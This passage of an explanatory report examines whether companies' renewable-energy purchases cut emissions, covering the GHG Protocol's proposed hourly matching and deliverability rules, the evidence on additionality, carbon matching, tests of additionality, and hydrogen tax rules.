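| Market-based, matched by hour, remainder at 0.48 tonnes, a typical rate for gas | 292,000 | 280,320 |
| Market-based, matched by hour, with a battery | 876,000 | 0 |

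The battery in the last row would have to store 1,600 megawatt-hours every day and release 100 megawatts through the sixteen dark hours. The example ignores the energy that batteries lose. The operator could also buy wind power for the night, but would need enough even on nights with little wind. Either way, reaching zero emissions in every hour costs more than buying a year's worth of midday solar certificates.

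### The proposed revision

In October 2025, the GHG Protocol proposed changes to close this gap, which a working group of about 45 experts had spent two years developing. The changes would keep both figures but tighten the rules for the market-based one. The draft text is in *Public Consultation Scope 2*.

Under *hourly matching*, a certificate would count only against electricity used in the same hour that the plant generated. Companies without hourly data could estimate it from standard profiles. The simplest profile divides annual consumption evenly over 8,760 hours, which would suit the data centre above because its demand is steady. If a solar farm's certificates are monthly, a company could use the farm's meter readings or a typical solar pattern for the region to divide the output by hour.

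Under *deliverability*, the plant would have to be where its power could plausibly reach the customer. In Europe this would mean the same electricity price zone. In the United States it would mean the same grid region, though the draft leaves open which of three maps to use. A company could also claim power from a neighbouring region in any hour when the price of electricity at the point of use was less than 1.05 times the price at the point of generation. A larger price difference suggests that the lines between them are full. The company could also qualify by holding exclusive transmission rights along the route.

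The draft would also let a company claim its proportional share of the output from plants that every customer already pays for, such as those supported through regulated tariffs, but not buy other customers' shares. If such plants supplied clean power equal to 20% of the region's consumption, the example data centre could claim 175,200 megawatt-hours and would need certificates for the other 700,800. For uncovered electricity, companies would have to use the rate for a residual mix or, if none was available, for fossil fuels. They could no longer use the grid average, so the table includes a row at the rate for gas.

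Two provisions would soften the change. Smaller companies, or companies whose electricity use in a grid region falls below a threshold, could continue to match by month or year. The draft does not set the threshold. The GHG Protocol's initial analysis found that a regional threshold could exempt most of the companies that report through the disclosure platform CDP and still cover the vast majority of electricity use. If the threshold applied by region, a large company could still match annually wherever it used little power. A "legacy clause" would protect long-term contracts signed under the old rules. Its terms could matter a great deal to Meta because most of the capacity it has contracted is not yet running.

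### Who wants it, and who does not

The GHG Protocol's consultation on Scope 2 accounting ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. In *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Accounting Consultation Feedback*, written for a Canadian group of renewable-energy buyers, Nellissery and Todea (2026) put the share with no or low support for hourly matching at 70%. They found limited support almost everywhere except Western Asia and Northern Africa. The exception means little, because those regions sent only five and three responses, according to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026).

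The same caution applies to the overall result. Companies made up 43.5% of respondents and industry groups nearly 10%, and both groups were among the least supportive. Programmes that collect emissions reports were more favourable, but only seven replied, and only four grid operators did. The GHG Protocol had said in advance that it would not treat the consultation as a vote.

Some opponents regard the market-based figure as a record of what a company bought, so they see no need for a physical link to what it used. Others worry about cost and missing data. They argue that if claims become too expensive, companies will voluntarily buy less clean power and grids will end up dirtier. Nellissery and Todea estimate that hourly matching would raise the cost of power purchase agreements by 98–139%, depending on the sector. The estimate comes from an organisation that lobbies for buyers, but the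 battery in the example suggests that an increase is plausible. Nellissery and Todea also calculate that annual matching already matches about 40% of hours, and they propose interim targets between that level and 100%.

Supporters of hourly matching reply that a company cannot have used solar power at midnight unless someone stored it, and that a figure implying otherwise misleads readers. They also expect it to change what companies buy. Midday certificates would become cheap in sunny regions and night-time ones expensive, which would reward batteries, wind farms and anything else that supplies power after dark. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, supports both hourly matching and deliverability. Britain's system operator, NESO, found that hourly matching could improve credibility and encourage storage.

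The GHG Protocol acknowledges that research on annual matching is mixed. Several studies found that annual matching without a deliverability rule can achieve little where renewable power is already competitive. Others found that annual purchases can make a difference in some settings, and at lower cost. Deliverability drew more support than hourly matching, including from academics, government institutions and consultants, although companies and industry groups were again unenthusiastic. Another group of respondents wanted claims limited to newer plants, which neither rule would require.

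In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board, which oversees the revision, asked the working group to develop several market-based approaches reflecting these different ideas of how the figure should drive change. The Board has not abandoned hourly matching, but it may no longer be the only rule for large companies. If the approaches remain separate in the final standard, a company might publish more than one market-based figure, or choose among them. Readers would then need to know which approach a company had used to report zero emissions.

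Before the July decision, the GHG Protocol expected to publish the new standard in late 2027 and phase it in over several years. Nellissery and Todea report that the next consultation is not due until the second quarter of 2027, which leaves little time to publish the standard by the end of that year. For now, companies may still use annual matching.

### Google's hourly certificates

Google has started to use hourly records without waiting for the rule. Stauffer's post *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (November 2026) describes how the company is expanding their use. A *granular certificate* is a renewable energy certificate that records the hour in which the electricity was generated. Most certificates have recorded only the month or quarter, as the Center for Resource Solutions' *Accounting for Transacted Timestamped Information Background Report* (2026) notes, and the systems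 for issuing and tracking hourly ones are still developing.

In the example, the solar farm would receive 300 certificates stamped noon to 1 p.m. each day. The data centre could retire 100 of them. The farm could sell the other 200 to customers using power in that hour, or they could stay attached to electricity that a battery stores and releases in the evening. Google gave batteries as a reason for the system in an earlier explainer, because without a time stamp nobody can check that clean power charged them. It piloted the idea in the American Midwest with M-RETS, a non-profit registry that tracks certificates. *Google-backed pilot demonstrates hourly carbon accounting for US BESS using granular certificates* (Bonner, 2026) describes a later trial, sponsored by Google, in which American grid batteries stored surplus energy and released it in hours when fossil plants were supplying more.

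Google's market-based figure for 2025 already uses these certificates, some from its long-term contracts and others bought on the market. Its 100% renewable claim, which Ernst & Young reviewed, is still annual. BusinessGreen's *Climate Group launches 24/7 Carbon Free Coalition* (2026) reports on a group of businesses formed in June to promote round-the-clock carbon-free electricity.

### Time and place, but not cause

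An hourly certificate from a plant that can deliver power to the data centre corrects two faults in the annual zero, because it records when and where the plant generated, but it does not show whether the plant would exist without the buyer. The 1960 dam in the earlier example could supply certificates for every hour of the night, on the right grid, and buying them would not change emissions.

The GHG Protocol classes scope 2 as attributional accounting. It is developing rules for estimating the effects of purchases, which companies would report separately from scope 2. Neither scope 2 method is designed to show whether buyers cause new wind and solar farms to be built, which would require evidence about energy markets.

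The difference can be large. Suppose, for simplicity, that each extra megawatt-hour of demand on the example grid causes 0.4 tonnes of emissions and each extra megawatt-hour of solar power prevents 0.4 tonnes. The new data centre then adds 350,400 tonnes. If the solar farm would have run anyway, buying its certificates prevents no emissions. If the farm exists only because of the contract, it prevents 350,400 tonnes, including emissions avoided when its surplus midday power goes to other customers.

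| Would the solar farm have run without the buyer? | Reported, matched by year (tonnes) | Reported, matched by hour (tonnes) | Net change in grid emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 233,600 | +350,400 |
| No | 0 | 233,600 | 0 |

Hourly matching moves the reported figure closer to the actual effect in the first row and further from it in the second. On a real grid, the second row would often be less favourable. Where midday solar is already plentiful, an extra solar farm may displace little fossil power, or grid operators may switch off some of its output. Buying electricity supplied at night could then prevent more emissions, and supporters of hourly matching rely on that difference. But if the operator in the example added the battery and reported zero emissions under hourly matching, the first row's net increase would still be 350,400 tonnes.

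## Would the wind or solar farm have been built without the buyer?

In the data-centre example, the purchase left 350,400 extra tonnes in the air if the solar farm would have been built without the buyer, and none if it wouldn't. A buyer can help get a new plant built by adding to its income, or by guaranteeing a price so that a bank will lend. Many buyers can also push up the price of certificates until more plants become worth building.

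### From the purchase to the plant

Suppose a solar farm must earn $40 per megawatt-hour over its life to repay its investors, and can sell its certificates for $3 per megawatt-hour. If the developer expects $38 from electricity sales and subsidies, the certificates decide whether the farm is built. If the developer expects $45, the farm is built anyway and the certificates are extra profit. If the developer expects $30, the farm isn't built even with the certificates. Certificate revenue changes whether a farm is built only when its other income falls short by less than the certificate price.

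Certificate prices have usually been low. *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment* (O'Shaughnessy, 2025), a report for the US Environmental Protection Agency, puts benchmark prices for American certificates at about $0.50 to $1.50 for much of the past decade, with a peak above $4 in 2022. The data company S&P Global reports that European certificates for 2025 traded at about €0.20 at the end of that year, before recovering to more than €1 in early 2026. A developer who plans to sell certificates year by year cannot be sure of even these sums, so investors may discount this income when deciding whether to fund a plant.

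A power purchase agreement can do more. The same farm might expect to earn $42 on average and still fail to get a loan, because electricity could sell for $25 for several years in a row. A contract that fixes the price removes that risk before construction starts. According to O'Shaughnessy, more than 90% of the American renewable capacity that opened in 2023 away from customers' sites had some kind of long-term contract.

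The buyer's contract adds no generation if an electricity supplier would have signed a similar one. The new farm may also displace another that would otherwise have been built. Solar farms in the same region all generate at midday, so each new one lowers the midday price and can make a rival's project unprofitable. Two developers may compete for the same grid connection.

Buying certificates raises their price only when they are scarce. Carbon Offset Guide's *Green Power Purchasing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* calls this highly unlikely, because existing plants supply far more certificates than voluntary buyers want. In Europe, companies can buy them from Norwegian dams that are much older than the certificate market. Buying one of these surplus certificates leaves plenty for the next buyer, so it gives developers no incentive to build.

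### Evidence from plants that exist

Corporate buyers have signed contracts for a great deal of new capacity. PV Tech's *US companies bought record amount of clean energy in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), an American trade body, showing contracts for 27.3 gigawatts in 2025 and more than 130 gigawatts since 2014. Brihi's *Carbon Savings Redefine Impact of Corporate Energy Deals*, written for the research firm BloombergNEF, links corporate agreements to 301 gigawatts of projects and credits them with avoiding 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The capacity totals include every contracted plant in full, even if it would have found another customer.

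To show that the contracts matter, CEBA commissioned the data company REsurety to examine the finances of 251 wind and solar projects in Texas, the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic region. CEBA's *Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025) reports that virtual power purchase agreements reduced the number of projects with negative cash flow by 80% in Texas and 90% in the other two markets, while certificates reduced it by 30%. This is good evidence that a price guarantee makes a project easier to finance, but it does not show who else would have offered one. O'Shaughnessy doubts that utilities could replace corporate buyers at the same speed and scale. In one set of American contracts, 73% of those with voluntary buyers fixed the price, compared with 56% of those with electricity suppliers.

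O'Shaughnessy also estimated how much new capacity all voluntary buying had driven. Between 2014 and 2023, selling certificates to voluntary buyers raised projects' revenue by about 8–14%. O'Shaughnessy assumed that each 1% of extra revenue brings 2–3% more renewable capacity. On that assumption, certificates drove 17–43% of the growth outside state mandates, or 7–18% of all renewable growth apart from hydropower. The 18% rises to 25% if every plant with a long-term voluntary contract is assumed to have depended on that contract.

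The assumed response to revenue comes from a single 2011 study of certificates that state mandates required electricity suppliers to buy. Brander, a professor of carbon accounting at the University of Edinburgh, points out that the estimate treats this response as representative (Brander, 2025). The method also credits a buyer whose contract secured a loan, even if another buyer would have signed the next day. O'Shaughnessy acknowledges this and calls the method unsuitable for analysing additionality. The 7–25% therefore estimates how much the buyers contributed to, which could be much more than they added.

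*Corporate Power Purchase Agreements and Renewable Energy Growth* (Backstrom, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2023) examines whether power purchase agreements increased renewable capacity in 2,313 American counties from 1990 to 2021. It uses data on more than 5,000 agreements and controls for income, population, state mandates and competition from gas. Each extra megawatt under a power purchase agreement was associated with about 1.5 megawatts of extra renewable capacity in the county. Agreements signed by companies and other non-utilities generally had a smaller effect than those signed by utilities.

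A result of 1 would mean little, because a one-megawatt plant with a contract adds one megawatt to its county whether or not it needed the contract. Only the excess over 1 suggests additional building, and the margin of error runs from about 1.01 to 1.99. Backstrom and colleagues note that their data exclude projects that never found funding. Comparing counties can also miss a wind farm that a developer abandoned in one county because a contract went to a rival in another.

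*Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, by Raphael Calel and co-authors, applies a sharper test to 1,350 wind farms in India, some of which earned carbon credits under the UN's Clean Development Mechanism. It looks for credited farms that were better investments than some that were built without credits. It estimates that at least 52% of the approved credits went to farms that would very likely have been built anyway. The true share could be higher, because the method catches only the clearest cases. These developers had to argue that they needed the credits before receiving any, whereas sellers of renewable energy certificates do not have to make that case.

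A 2022 study by Anders Bjørn of the Technical University of Denmark and co-authors examined 115 companies over five years. Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* reports that the companies claimed a 31% cut in emissions from purchased energy. Two thirds of that cut came from renewable energy certificates that probably had no effect, which left a real cut of about 10%. The 10% figure depends on the judgement that those certificates changed nothing. In Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*, Lesley Hunter of the American Council on Renewable Energy defended the certificates, saying that continued demand for them matters to how the market functions.

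### Running the same grid with and without the buyers

Records of real plants cannot show what developers would have built without corporate buyers. A model can simulate what happens with and without them, although its answer depends on what the modellers assume about everyone else. *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (Xu, Ricks and colleagues, *Joule*, 2024) did this for the western United States, using a model that chose the cheapest set of power plants to meet demand in 2030. In the main runs, companies accounting for 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand bought clean electricity, either in California or in Wyoming and Colorado. Only new plants in the buyers' own zone could count.

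With annual matching, the buyers mostly chose the cheapest technology, which was solar in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. Other developers then built less of it, by almost exactly the same amount, so emissions hardly changed. With hourly matching, buyers also had to pay for clean power when wind and sun were scarce, and gas and coal plants ran less. In California, full hourly matching cut emissions by more than 0.25 tonnes for each megawatt-hour the buyers used, a larger cut than if their demand had disappeared. Full matching raised the cost of their electricity by up to $27 per megawatt-hour, but matching 84% of consumption by the hour added only about $8.

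The result for annual matching depends on a surplus of certificates. In ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), a record of questions and answers from a webinar on the study, the modellers put the supply of qualifying certificates at 43% of the western grid's demand, while state mandates required only 34%. Xu and colleagues then added a rule that 80% of all electricity must be carbon-free, when the grid would otherwise have reached 74%. Under that rule, a company that used a certificate left electricity suppliers one short, so somebody had to build another plant. Annual matching reduced emissions at a cost of $10–40 a tonne, compared with $20–100 for hourly matching.

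Subsidies matter for the same reason. The model included the tax credits of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which Congress cut short for wind and solar in 2025. With less subsidy, fewer projects can pay for themselves and more may need a corporate buyer. *Literature Review on the Consequential Effects of Matching Rules* (Malissard and Bertrand, 2026) describes a model by Gagnon and Brown that supports this. In that model, annual matching had almost no effect when government support was strong but a visible effect when it was weak, especially once the buyers made up about a quarter of commercial and industrial demand.

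Lissy Langer and co-authors reviewed studies of this kind in *Does the purchase of voluntary renewable energy certificates lead to emission reductions?* (2024). They concluded that annual matching does not cut emissions significantly under recent government policies, because the purchases displace projects that the market would otherwise have built. Hourly matching did cut emissions when companies signed contracts with new local plants.

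Annual matching does better in European modelling. Malissard and Bertrand report that Riepin and Brown simulated purchases by buyers who account for 10% of Germany's commercial and industrial demand. Annual matching cut emissions by 11 million tonnes a year and full hourly matching by 14 million, so the near-zero effect in the American West is not a general rule. But European power stations operate under a cap on emissions, so even a wind farm that exists only because of its buyer may free permits for other polluters to use. Langer, Bruninx and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring low-emission electricity purchasing requires a broader systems perspective*, argue that analysts need to consider purchasing rules together with emissions trading and renewable mandates.

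O'Shaughnessy objects that models like that of Xu and colleagues overstate how much the market would build by itself. Less than 10% of the new American capacity in 2023 opened without a long-term contract, and real projects also face delays over permits and grid connections. The first point is a serious problem for any model that assumes developers build whenever the average price is high enough. But delays over grid connections can also support the modellers' conclusion, because if connections limit how much developers can build, a corporate contract may affect which solar farms go ahead but not how many.

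Xu and colleagues required every purchase to come from a new plant and asked what else changed as a result, so they did not test whether a company's contract leads to a new plant. Their finding in favour of hourly matching also does not apply to a company that matches its consumption with power from an old dam.

### Contracts with plants that already run

Technology companies also buy power from old plants. In 2025, Google agreed to buy up to 3,000 megawatts of American hydropower from Brookfield, starting with two old dams in Pennsylvania. Amazon agreed to buy 1,920 megawatts from Talen's Susquehanna nuclear station, which has operated in the same state since the 1980s. Both kinds of plant can supply power at night, which makes them valuable for hourly matching. But if a new data centre takes the output of a station that would have run anyway, the customers who used that output must get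 their electricity elsewhere, and some of it will come from fossil fuel.

The argument for such deals is that an old plant may need the money too. A nuclear station can close early if its revenue does not cover its costs, and a dam eventually needs new turbines. Xu and colleagues accept that buying from an existing plant is additional if the revenue saves it from closure, though they left that case out for simplicity. When they raised corporate participation to very high levels, the demand for new plants began to push existing clean ones out of the market, so a rule that accepted only new plants could do some damage.

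How much of the output is additional depends on what the owner would have done without the buyer. Suppose a dam generates 500,000 megawatt-hours a year, and its owner would have closed it at the end of 2035 rather than replace the turbines. A technology company signs a contract to buy the output from 2026 to 2045, which pays for the replacement. Of the 10 million megawatt-hours it buys, the 5 million generated after 2035 are additional. If high electricity prices would have led the owner to replace the turbines anyway, none would be additional. The company can claim zero emissions for all 10 million in both cases.

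The relevant evidence for Susquehanna and the Pennsylvania dams would be the owners' own forecasts of revenue and repair costs without the contracts. A plant's age or a promise to spend money on it is not enough to show whether the contracts made a difference.

### The complaint to the GHG Protocol

The proposed scope 2 rules would require hourly matching and deliverability but would not require the purchase to cause any new generation (additionality). Bjørn, Gebara and Brander (2025), in *Untangling deliverability, additionality and double counting related to renewable energy certificates*, warn against treating hourly matching and deliverability as a substitute for additionality. Additionality does not guarantee deliverability either, since a wind farm on an isolated island may exist only because a company paid for it, yet be unable to send that company power.

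Bjørn and colleagues say that purchases without additionality may not help the climate. They also see no reason to assign a company the emissions of a particular plant unless the company caused that plant's generation, because many plants supply a grid at any moment. On this view, the emissions figure itself should account for additionality, not only the separate reporting of effects that the GHG Protocol is planning.

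All three researchers then joined three staff of WattTime, a non-profit that supplies data on how power use affects emissions, in a formal complaint. They argued that the Protocol had justified its proposal with studies that tested hourly matching, deliverability and new plants together, but had left out the requirement for new plants. Their first example was Xu and colleagues' paper. They took no position on whether the Protocol should require all three conditions, but concluded that the proposal "lacks any scientific basis for driving real decarbonization".

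The complaint also cites Galzi's 2023 study of French certificates, which found that the system benefited large old hydropower plants almost exclusively, despite deliverability requirements. Galzi recommended issuing certificates only to new plants, or labelling them so that customers could tell new plants from old ones. The complaint points out that American and European rules for hydrogen made with clean electricity already require new generation.

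Bassen (2026), chair of the Protocol's Independent Standards Board, replied on 24 August that the Protocol could not comment on the specific issues while it was still setting the standard. Bassen said the working group would give them "due consideration" and the Board would then review them. In the reply, Bassen did not dispute the complaint's account of the studies.

That account is accurate for Xu and colleagues. But a 2026 model of the whole United States by Bistline and co-authors did test hourly matching with local plants that need not be new, which is close to what the Protocol proposes. Malissard and Bertrand give these results for annual cuts in emissions:

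| Rule for the purchases | Cut if 10% of commercial and industrial demand takes part (million tonnes) | Cut if 50% takes part (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by year, new and local plants | 1 | 20 |
| Matched by hour, local plants | Little or none | 224 |
| Matched by hour, new plants | Little or none | 275 |
| Matched by hour, new and local plants | 42 | 466 |

At 50% participation, hourly matching with local plants achieves nearly half of what it does when the plants must also be new, probably because existing clean plants cannot cover that much demand in every hour and buyers have to pay for more plants. At 10%, the existing plants are probably enough. The complaint's claim that the proposal has no scientific basis is therefore too sweeping, but the more favourable result requires far more buyers than there are today. O'Shaughnessy puts all voluntary purchases in 2023, including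 those by households, at about 8% of American electricity sales. If businesses account for two thirds of sales nationally, as they roughly do in Xu and colleagues' western regions, that equals about 12% of commercial and industrial demand.

### Matching carbon instead of hours

Meta's staff have proposed a different rule, under which a company balances tonnes of carbon dioxide without having to match its consumption and purchased generation hour by hour. The rule uses the *marginal emission rate*, the change in a grid's emissions caused by one more or one fewer megawatt-hour of demand or supply. For each hour, the company multiplies its consumption by the rate where it uses the power, and its purchased generation by the rate where the plant runs. It can claim zero emissions if, over the year, the total for generation is at least as large as the total for consumption.

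A data centre that uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid with a marginal rate of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour has to balance 350,400 tonnes. The company could do so with 438,000 megawatt-hours from solar farms on a coal-heavy grid with a marginal rate of 0.8, but would need 1,752,000 on a sunny grid where the midday rate has fallen to 0.2. The rule therefore rewards companies for buying where clean power displaces the most carbon, which may be far from their data centres. According to Xu and colleagues, Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have announced plans to take this approach.

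Avila, He and colleagues (2025) set out the mathematics in *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization*. In their simplest example, a data centre draws 45 megawatts from a cheap clean plant and a dirtier one that emits 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour. The line from the clean plant is full. Because of how current divides between the lines, each extra megawatt at the data centre makes the dirty plant generate two more and the clean plant one less. The data centre's marginal rate is therefore 1.8 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and its footprint is 81 tonnes an hour, although the whole grid emits only 27. The method assigns the power lines a combined footprint of minus 54 tonnes an hour, which makes up the difference. It therefore gives credit for adding capacity to a congested line, which neither of the present scope 2 figures does.

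Avila and colleagues judge accounting methods by whether they avoid double counting, reflect deliverability, respond quickly to changes on the grid and encourage investment, but not by whether a particular plant would have existed without the buyer. Their marginal rates describe how today's plants respond to a small change, but over several years developers also change which plants they build. Xu and colleagues found that carbon matching worked no better than annual matching in most cases. In the buyers' calculations, a new solar farm displaced gas, but in the long run it mainly displaced another developer's solar farm. In the California case with 25% participation, carbon matching reduced emissions slightly, at a cost of $140 a tonne.

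That test was not entirely fair to the proposal, because Xu and colleagues allowed purchases only in the buyer's own zone. This ruled out the coal-heavy grids where carbon matching should do best. A solar farm on such a grid can prevent far more emissions than one in California. But the buyer receives credit for every tonne even if the developer would have built the farm anyway.

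## Which tests of additionality can an outsider check?

Nobody can observe whether a solar farm would have been built without its buyer, so certification schemes and governments use indirect tests. The GHG Protocol is considering such tests for its planned rules on the effects of electricity purchases, and its consultation document, *Consequential Electricity-Sector Emissions Impacts*, describes nine. Those that need only a published law or a signed contract are the easiest to check, but they tend to reveal the least about what would otherwise have happened. Others need the developer's private forecasts.

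### Laws, dates and contracts

A project fails the *regulatory test* if a law already requires it. An assessor needs to see the law and any obligations attached to the plant, which are usually public. A solar farm that would be very profitable without certificates still passes, because no law forces anyone to build it. An assessor who reads "required" too broadly could also fail projects that should pass. Respondents to the consultation warned that a national net-zero target should not disqualify every project in the country.

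Emissions caps are harder to classify. The GHG Protocol's *Consequential electric sector emissions impact measure subgroup* (2025), minutes of a meeting of the experts who drafted the proposals, records one member's view that no project can avoid emissions if a cap truly fixes the total. The member added that in practice governments grant exceptions and change their caps, so a project can still avoid emissions. The group left the question open.

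The *timing test* checks whether the incentive came early enough to influence the decision to build. The assessor compares the date of the buyer's contract with the date the developer committed money to the project. If the developer signs the contract in March and commits the money in April, the project passes, even if the developer would have committed it without the contract.

A strict version can also fail projects that needed a buyer. *GHG Protocol Electricity-Sector Consequential Methods Public Consultation Response* (2026), from the American renewable energy trade group ACORE, points out that developers start planning long before they find a buyer, often knowing that they can't build without one. ACORE would therefore use the start of construction as the cut-off. Even that could exclude a project that runs out of money halfway through construction and is finished only because a buyer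 signs up.

The *contract length test* treats a long contract as evidence that the buyer gave lenders the certainty they needed. Respondents often suggested a minimum of five to ten years. When the drafters considered ten, the GHG Protocol's staff asked for robust evidence for that number. A company that buys a plant outright, or signs a short contract at a high price, would fail a test with a fixed minimum. A plant with a long enough contract would pass even if several other buyers had competed for it.

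Brander (2025) separates causality from additionality. A buyer shows causality if its contract leads to a plant being built. Additionality also requires that the plant would not have been built otherwise. Brander thinks a contract of ten years or more can be enough to show causality, and that scope 2 accounting needs only causality. Carbon offsetting needs additionality, and a ten-year contract does not show whether another buyer would have signed instead.

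### Forecasts and obstacles

The *financial analysis test* comes closest to examining the counterfactual. An assessor compares the return a project would earn without the incentive with the return its investors require. In the earlier example, a solar farm needs $40 per megawatt-hour and its certificates sell for $3. The project passes the test if its forecast income from other sources is $38, because it needs the certificates to reach $40, but fails if that forecast is $45.

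But the forecast covers decades of electricity prices, and cutting the $45 by 15% brings it to about $38. An auditor can check the arithmetic and ask whether the banks saw the same forecast, but cannot observe what prices the developer expected. The test can also fail a farm that needed its buyer, such as the earlier farm that expected $42 on average but could not get a loan.

Developers rarely want to publish these forecasts. Brander replies that an accredited auditor can check them in confidence, and that thousands of projects have gone through financial tests in carbon credit programmes. The public would then have to trust the auditor. According to WattTime's *Making RECs Matter Again*, the certificate seller Ever.green instead requires developers to attest in their contracts that the certificate sale improves a key financial measure, such as revenue or rate of return. On its own, that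 statement would also be true of the farm expecting $45, whose income would rise to $48.

To pass the *barrier test*, a developer has to show that the incentive overcame an obstacle that would have stopped the project, such as a lack of finance or access to technology. The evidence might be letters from banks that refused a loan. Most projects meet obstacles, so a developer can present an ordinary delay as a decisive obstacle. A small developer with poor records could fail the test even if it faced a real obstacle.

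### Categories and benchmarks

The other four tests assess a project mainly by its type or against a benchmark, much as pellet auditors classify wood as residue or sawlog.

A project fails the *common practice test* if similar ones are already widespread in the region without the incentive. The assessor needs market data, including how the comparable plants were financed. An unusual project passes even if it is highly profitable. ACORE objects that established technologies may still need a long-term buyer, so a solar farm could fail because its neighbours had found buyers. A common technology can also still displace fossil power, as other respondents objected, but that affects how much the plant cuts emissions, not whether it needed the buyer.

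The *first-of-its-kind test* requires evidence that nobody has used the technology in that market before, or at that scale. The test does not consider financing, so a pioneering plant passes even if a government grant already covers its costs, and the second plant fails however hard it is to finance.

Under a *performance standard*, a project qualifies if it does better than a set benchmark, such as an emissions rate. The data are simple, but every wind farm beats an emissions benchmark, whether or not it has a buyer. If the benchmark were the share of renewables on the regional grid, a wind farm in a region where that share exceeded the limit would fail even if it needed the money.

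A *positive list* names in advance the types of project that a programme treats as additional, such as off-grid renewables. An assessor only has to confirm that the project fits the description. Whoever writes the list makes the difficult judgement. If they update it too slowly, projects using technologies that have become profitable will still pass. Projects of unlisted types fail whatever their finances. ACORE wants the list to cover wind and solar projects with certain kinds of contract, which would make it resemble the contract length test.

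### What respondents would accept

The consultation drew 185 responses. The GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026), a summary published in July, gives these results as shares of the people who answered each question:

| Test | Would require it | Would make it optional | Consider it feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | 64% | 20% | 82% |
| Timing | 49% | 29% | 74% |
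| Contract length | 24% | 40% | 48% |
| Common practice | 22% | 32% | 40% |
| Financial analysis | 17% | 54% | 45% |
| Positive list | 17% | 54% | 59% |
| Barrier | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| Performance standard | 14% | 38% | 43% |
| First of its kind | 10% | 36% | 36% |

Many respondents considered financial analysis one of the strongest tests, but they also rated it the most difficult because it depends on confidential data. One in ten thought none of the nine tests was feasible. Only one verification firm responded, so the last column mostly records what companies, consultants and campaigners think auditors could do. Center for Resource Solutions (2026) judged feasibility by what a buyer is likely to know, so it left out the financial, barrier and common practice tests. These depend on project finances or market information that buyers often lack.

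A few respondents proposed requiring certificates to sell for at least about 15% of the average electricity price, which anyone could check from market prices. This test would rule out most of the cheap certificates described earlier. It would also exclude the farm that expects $38 and needs $3 more, because $3 is less than 15% of $38, which is $5.70.

*Identifying options for additionality tests in the context of scope 2* (Schäfer, Gebara and colleagues, 2025) reviews the tests that a revised scope 2 standard could use and concludes that renewable projects would probably need a combination of them. According to the formal complaint to the GHG Protocol, *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol’s Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026), the tests reviewed include all of those above except contract length, plus a quasi-experimental test, which compares projects that received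 an incentive with similar ones that did not. That method can estimate what share of a large group needed the incentive, but it can't show whether a particular solar farm did. Three of the four researchers behind the review also signed the complaint, so its praise for the review is not independent support.

Existing programmes combine tests. The UN's Clean Development Mechanism requires the regulatory, timing and common practice tests, and lets developers choose between financial and barrier analysis. Combining tests removes some errors, but a profitable project can still pass several weak tests, as the record of the mechanism's Indian wind farms suggests.

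Stricter tests can also turn away projects that need the money. Suppose that 50 of 100 wind farms need a buyer and 50 do not. A lenient programme passes all 50 that need one and 40 of the others, so 44% of its approvals are wrong. A stricter programme passes 30 that need a buyer and 10 that do not, which cuts wrong approvals to 25% but rejects 20 farms that needed the money. The GHG Protocol says that no level of strictness is technically correct, because reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

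### How hydrogen law replaced the question with a date

Governments have had to make this choice for hydrogen. An electrolyser uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, and it can raise emissions if fossil plants generate more power to supply it. The complaint to the GHG Protocol cites modelling by Ricks and co-authors, who found that hourly matching had no effect on emissions without a requirement for additional clean plants.

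The American tax credit for clean hydrogen, known as 45V, tests additionality mainly through an age limit. The power plant must have started operating no more than 36 months before the hydrogen plant did. A hydrogen plant that opened in January 2027 could use a wind farm that opened in January 2024 or later. An outsider can check both dates, but a wind farm that opened in 2025 with another customer already signed up would also qualify. The Internal Revenue Service refused to extend the limit because it feared that older plants "may not be truly incremental".

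An age limit also excludes old plants that would close without a new customer. Energy Innovation's *What to Know About Final 45V Tax Credit Rules for Electrolytic Hydrogen* describes the Treasury's exception for nuclear reactors at risk of retirement. Up to 200 megawatts of a reactor's output can qualify if the reactor sells into an organised power market or is the only one at its site. The reactor must also be directly connected to the electrolyser or have a ten-year contract with it, and meet a test of financial risk. According to Troutman's *IRS Issues Final Regulations on Clean Hydrogen Tax Credits*, the financial test uses average annual receipts for any two years from 2017 to 2021.

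Auditors can check those receipts, whereas they could not verify a forecast that a reactor would close. But a reactor that struggled in 2018 may be profitable now that data centres are competing for its power. King & Spalding's *Treasury and IRS Issue Final Regulations Implementing Section 45V* lists two more routes: fossil plants with recently installed carbon capture, and existing clean plants in California and Washington state. The rules also require hourly matching from 2030.

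Few projects may reach that stage. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), hydrogen plants must start construction by the end of 2027 to receive the credit under a 2025 law, five years earlier than the original deadline.

The EU's 2023 rules for renewable hydrogen require the electricity to come from a new, unsubsidised plant under a long-term power purchase agreement. The ban on subsidies is a crude financial test, since a subsidised plant already has another source of income. A plant can fail even if its subsidy was too small to get it built, and an unsubsidised wind farm can pass even if its site is so windy that it needed no help. Langer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the plant must also be in the same electricity price zone as the hydrogen producer and, from 2030, generate the electricity in the same hour it is used. There are exceptions for grids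 with more than 90% renewable power or emissions below about 65 grams per kilowatt-hour.

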